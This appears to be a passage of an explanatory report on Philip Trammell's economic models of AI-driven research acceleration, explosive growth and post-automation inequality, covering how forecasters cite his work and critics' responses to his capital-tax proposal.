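- If P grows at least as fast as R, the limit doesn't matter and the standard result holds.
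- If P grows faster than technology in general but more slowly than R, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell argues that no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, too many to store. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. If a project needs ten successive rounds of experiments that take three days each, it takes 30 days whether there are a hundred researchers or a million. Faster chips could shorten each round, but more chips of the same kind could not.

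Large teams also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AI systems should do this better than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share records instantly. Trammell expects a large jump in coordination when machines take over research, but there would still be a limit. Better memory and more direct communication between AI agents might raise that limit a great deal, but they would help less with experiments that have to run in sequence.

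The argument weakens a common way of forecasting an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, used past data to argue that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In the standard model, the test is whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it. Trammell agrees that if quality has grown more slowly than effort, better algorithms alone won't cause an explosion. If it has grown faster, he thinks they might, but only if P keeps up, and data from a period when researchers were scarce are little help in predicting whether it will.

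Those data are weak anyway. Estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out, and research effort and progress are both hard to measure. The same essay mentions limited parallelizability as a reason not to extend the standard model far beyond past experience. So the worry predates Trammell's work, as he acknowledges. His contribution was to add it to the model and work out which growth rates matter.

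He does not estimate how fast P grows, and he still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. Each system could develop better judgment about which experiments to run. AI systems presumably won't leave to start rival companies, as human researchers do. Developers could make them think more differently from one another than people do. At present they think too much alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The limit also leaves open the review's other route to rapid growth, machines that build machines, because that route doesn't require faster research.

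Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI companies now report that AI is accelerating their own research. Epoch AI has also produced public evidence by studying 41 core contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and asking AI judges how long their work would have taken without AI. By the judges' estimates, 8% of the days on which someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier.

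This suggests that engineers can already use a lot of additional machine effort, so P is not yet limiting them much. It gives little evidence of where the limit lies, because an engineer with several agents is far from a company with millions of virtual researchers, and some of the gain may come from better agents rather than more of them. People also still do part of the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee.

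For now, tasks that AI can't do may be the more important limit. In Tadepalli's model, making AI researchers cheaper to run eventually stops helping much, because progress also depends on the tasks that people still have to do. Trammell's limit would still apply even if AI could do those tasks too.

Trammell proposes a direct test in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. If groups beyond a certain size do no better, researchers could then measure how much that limit rises with better coordination tools. Another approach is to examine past improvements to such a model to see which ones people could have found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

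### What others were building

Trammell was one of several economists organizing the subject. Korinek launched an online graduate course on the economics of AI in December 2021, eight months before Trammell's first summer school at Oxford. Korinek's center at the University of Virginia opened in the same month as the Stanford course.

A month later, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal brought economists to Stanford for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. They asked the speakers to assume that AI would become something like what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and to work out the consequences for their own fields. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026) collected the papers in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The three also published a research agenda for the subject.

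The volume is much broader than Trammell's work. Agrawal and colleagues explain in the introduction that its sixteen chapters deal with competition, company structure, jobs, the meaning of work, science and public finance. Growth theory plays a fairly small part. The chapter closest to Trammell's recent research is Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, which relates the speed of progress to the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. None of the fourteen chapters in the first four parts was written or co-written by Trammell. In the fifth part, on policy, Korinek and Lockwood discuss how governments could raise tax revenue once wages are no longer a large source of income.

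## How often are his models cited in AI forecasting debates, and by whom?

RePEc, a large index of economics research, records few citations of Trammell's best-known paper, his review with Korinek. In April 2026 it listed four works that cited the NBER version, the same number as in July 2025.

One of the four is Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever human minds can. The others are Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a 2024 article that is unnamed in the index, and Pierre Mandon's *Beyond the AI Divide* (2025), a World Bank working paper on how well countries have prepared for AI.

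Trammell and Korinek's review has more citations than the four RePEc lists. RePEc leaves out two major reports on AI and explosive growth that cite the review, Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). One likely reason is that citations go to different versions of the review. RePEc shows the same four citations for a 2024 reissue by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, but in July 2025 its entry did not link to the original 2020 Oxford paper, the version Erdil and Besiroglu cite. RePEc also depends on data from publishers, so it tends to miss forum posts and reports on organizations' own websites, such as Davidson's. Google Scholar and similar services search more widely and usually give higher totals.

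### What forecasters take from the review

Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder that wanted to know how far off transformative AI was so that it could decide which causes to support. A colleague had defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year, and had estimated that it would probably arrive this century. Davidson found no strong economic reasons to rule out such growth, which would have meant the estimate was wrong.

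The review was one of four works that Davidson studied most closely to learn how capable AI would have to be to cause explosive growth. In many of the models, the crucial condition is an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one. Davidson therefore used the review mainly as a guide to other economists' models.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. This figure combined two estimates: a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a chance of more than one third that it would then cause explosive growth. Growth models can inform only the second estimate. Davidson based the first on a survey of AI researchers, estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and comparisons with earlier technologies.

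Erdil and Besiroglu rely more heavily on the mathematics. They derive for themselves the review's condition for hyperbolic growth when machines do both research and production. Using the estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that this condition requires the exponent on capital in the production function to exceed 0.68. They credit Trammell and Korinek, among others, with pointing out that such models produce explosive growth.

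They also cite the review in a calculation about saving. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000. In a simple model without technological progress, output would then grow by more than 30% a year as long as people saved at least 20% of their income. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the review for the point that AI could raise saving, by making investment more productive and by shifting wealth to people who save a lot. Trammell later returned to that shift in wealth in his most widely discussed essay.

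The most recent of these works, Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), comes from Anthropic's research institute. It presents three scenarios in which AI makes US GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%.

Korinek and colleagues write that their model builds on the review's framework, but they don't use its most dramatic results. They assume that tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, and that physical tasks still hold research back. Automating research therefore raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They acknowledge their model leaves out some of the feedback that could cause an explosion. They also use the word "transformative" more loosely than the review did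 in 2025. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, but capital still can't drive growth on its own.

Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario with other work to judge whether its numbers are reasonable. That work includes Korinek and Suh's paper, a later model by Davidson of how fast AI could take off, Epoch AI's GATE model of automation and growth, and *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. They don't include the review, which makes sense because it doesn't give growth rates for particular years.

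### Who cites it, and who doesn't

Many of the citations come from people close to Trammell. Korinek co-wrote *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* and the Anthropic paper, which Chad Jones, another of Trammell's collaborators, also worked on. Trammell and Korinek both reviewed drafts of Davidson's report. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their paper at Epoch AI, which Trammell later joined, and Korinek gave feedback on it. Such ties are normal in a small field, but they make the citations weaker evidence that the review persuaded outsiders. Mandon's World Bank paper is the only one of these works from an official body, and it covers countries' readiness for AI rather than how fast AI will make them grow.

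Citation counts also miss some of Trammell's influence. For example, Jones and Tonetti thank him in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They find that automation speeds up growth only very gradually, because output depends on the tasks people still do. He was therefore also in contact with economists whose models predict much slower change than the review's most dramatic scenarios.

Skeptics have tended to criticize numerical forecasts. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the American think tank FAI, criticizes Davidson as well as Erdil and Besiroglu. It argues that their results rest on a "knife-edge", because diminishing returns eventually set in if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1. That is true if technology doesn't improve, but in Erdil and Besiroglu's main model AI also improves technology, so the exponent only has to exceed 0.68.

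Daron Acemoglu, a prominent skeptic of large economic gains from AI, commented on an earlier version of the Anthropic paper, whose modest scenario is only slightly above his own estimate. The paper builds on the review, but the fact that he commented on it doesn't show what he thinks of Trammell's models.

### *Capital in the 22nd Century*

Trammell reached many more people with an essay about inequality that he wrote with Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast on AI. They published it on December 29, 2025, and within a couple of weeks economists, technology writers and AI bloggers were arguing about it. Patel's audience surely explains some of that attention.

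In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past because capital and labor were gross complements, so when the rich accumulated capital, they lowered its return and raised wages. They compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging new ones, water eventually becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. As evidence that capital and labor were complements, Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States.

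Full automation would end this correction and give owners of capital nearly all income, so income inequality would depend on who owns capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. But poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses, which would gain little from automation, while the richest 1% own 54% of the public shares that American households hold. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the income Gini could reach something like 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

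Inequality could keep rising after that. If one family's fortune grew by 12% a year and everyone else's by 10%, the family's wealth would grow about six times as much as other people's over a century. Trammell and Patel expect such gaps because some people will always save more and because the fastest-growing companies often stay private, which keeps small investors out. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also find it harder to catch up, because their underused labor would no longer attract investment.

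Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. Coordination would matter more than it does today because robot factories could operate almost anywhere. If capital earned 100% a year and investors put all new investment in the country with lower taxes, that country could have twice as much capital as its rival within a year. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth, but consider it practically the only way to limit inequality.

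The essay does not forecast when any of this will happen. A footnote added in January cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for the full automation of work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. Trammell added that a steady stream of new goods might slow or even block the acceleration of growth, though probably not forever.

### Would workers' share really fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income might rise a lot, but not that it would reach 100%. For that to happen, he argues, capital would have to grow forever relative to labor, unless machines are perfect substitutes for people. People will keep adding capital only if it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. If savers want 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, new capital has to earn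 more than 33%, however much already exists. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital earning 70% or 80% of income.

But most of that 30% is obsolescence, and faster progress also makes new machines cheaper. If the price of a given robot falls by 25% a year, its owner loses a quarter of its value, but a dollar buys a third more robots the next year. As long as the value of each robot's work doesn't fall toward zero, the income from a dollar's worth of new robots keeps rising until it exceeds 33%. Physical wear and scarce land are more serious obstacles. But if land limits growth, landowners may receive the income that capital doesn't, which would not help workers.

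Albrecht has a stronger case on taxes. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, taxing capital leads them to save less, which lowers wages as long as workers still need capital. An international agreement can keep people from moving their capital abroad without making them save more. Trammell and Patel are mainly describing the world after full automation, while Albrecht is worried about the decades before it. His argument is a good reason not to introduce the tax too early.

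On January 3, before Albrecht's article appeared, Trammell and Patel added a passage for economists on taxing consumption instead. In an economy driven by capital, a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But a few people could still end up owning all the capital, which Trammell and Patel want to prevent because ownership brings political power.

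Other critics argued that people will always want some things from other people. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published on Stratechery, the technology analyst Ben Thompson points out that farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, while people found new and better-paid work. He expects demand for human art, companionship and podcasts to survive even if machines can do every job.

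Trammell took this objection seriously. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he shows that even a mild preference for human work could keep the labor share high. Suppose a person's well-being is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. Machines can add up to 10 units of well-being and people only 1. But each person can supply only so much labor, while machines can multiply. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect how much people value a little more of each good, labor receives about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. People have so many machine-made goods by then that they hardly value more of them. Standard models tend to miss this because they combine consumer goods and machines into a single "output". In those models, labor can stay scarce only if people are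 also needed to build the machines.

Even so, he thinks labor's share will probably fall toward zero, for several reasons:

- Natural beaches, historical artifacts and newly invented goods may stay scarce too, and compete with human services for people's money.
- Countries and companies may keep spending on weapons, lawyers and marketing to get ahead of their rivals, however much they already have.
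- Some people may never have enough of certain things that machines can provide, such as extra years of life or money to give away.
- Enjoying human services takes time. Someone with far better entertainment at home might not go to a concert even if it were free.

These arguments make a high labor share less likely, but they don't rule it out. Some, such as the one about rivalry, might only stop labor's share from rising to 100%. Forethought quotes Trammell's description of the essay as "a collection of arguments of varying rigor". He notes that a few star performers could keep the labor share up while most people's wages became a tiny part of the economy, leaving the problem of inequality much the same. He and the economist Alex Imas discussed the same subject in a June 2026 episode of Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast, "What remains scarce after AGI?"

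### Would people still own the machines?

Critics who worry about losing control of AI, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, questioned the essay's assumptions. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz agreed that its conclusion follows from them but found them implausible. Trammell and Patel assume that people survive, keep control of governments and keep owning most capital. If AI systems could own property, they would probably be better investors than people and end up with nearly everything. Mowshowitz also doubted that inequality would matter much if everyone were safe and rich. Patel disagreed, saying it would be hard to justify some families owning galaxies even if everyone else earned millions.

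Control matters for the essay's proposal because a tax on capital needs a government that ordinary people can influence. Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production could keep some power because they could still cause destruction. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whose objection Mowshowitz endorsed, replied that people's capacity for violence would lose its value too. A state that runs on machines has little to fear from a virus, and a population able to threaten it would give it a reason to tighten control. Trammell and Patel argue only that it should be possible, "with some imagination", to design a system that keeps power widely shared, and they don't describe one.
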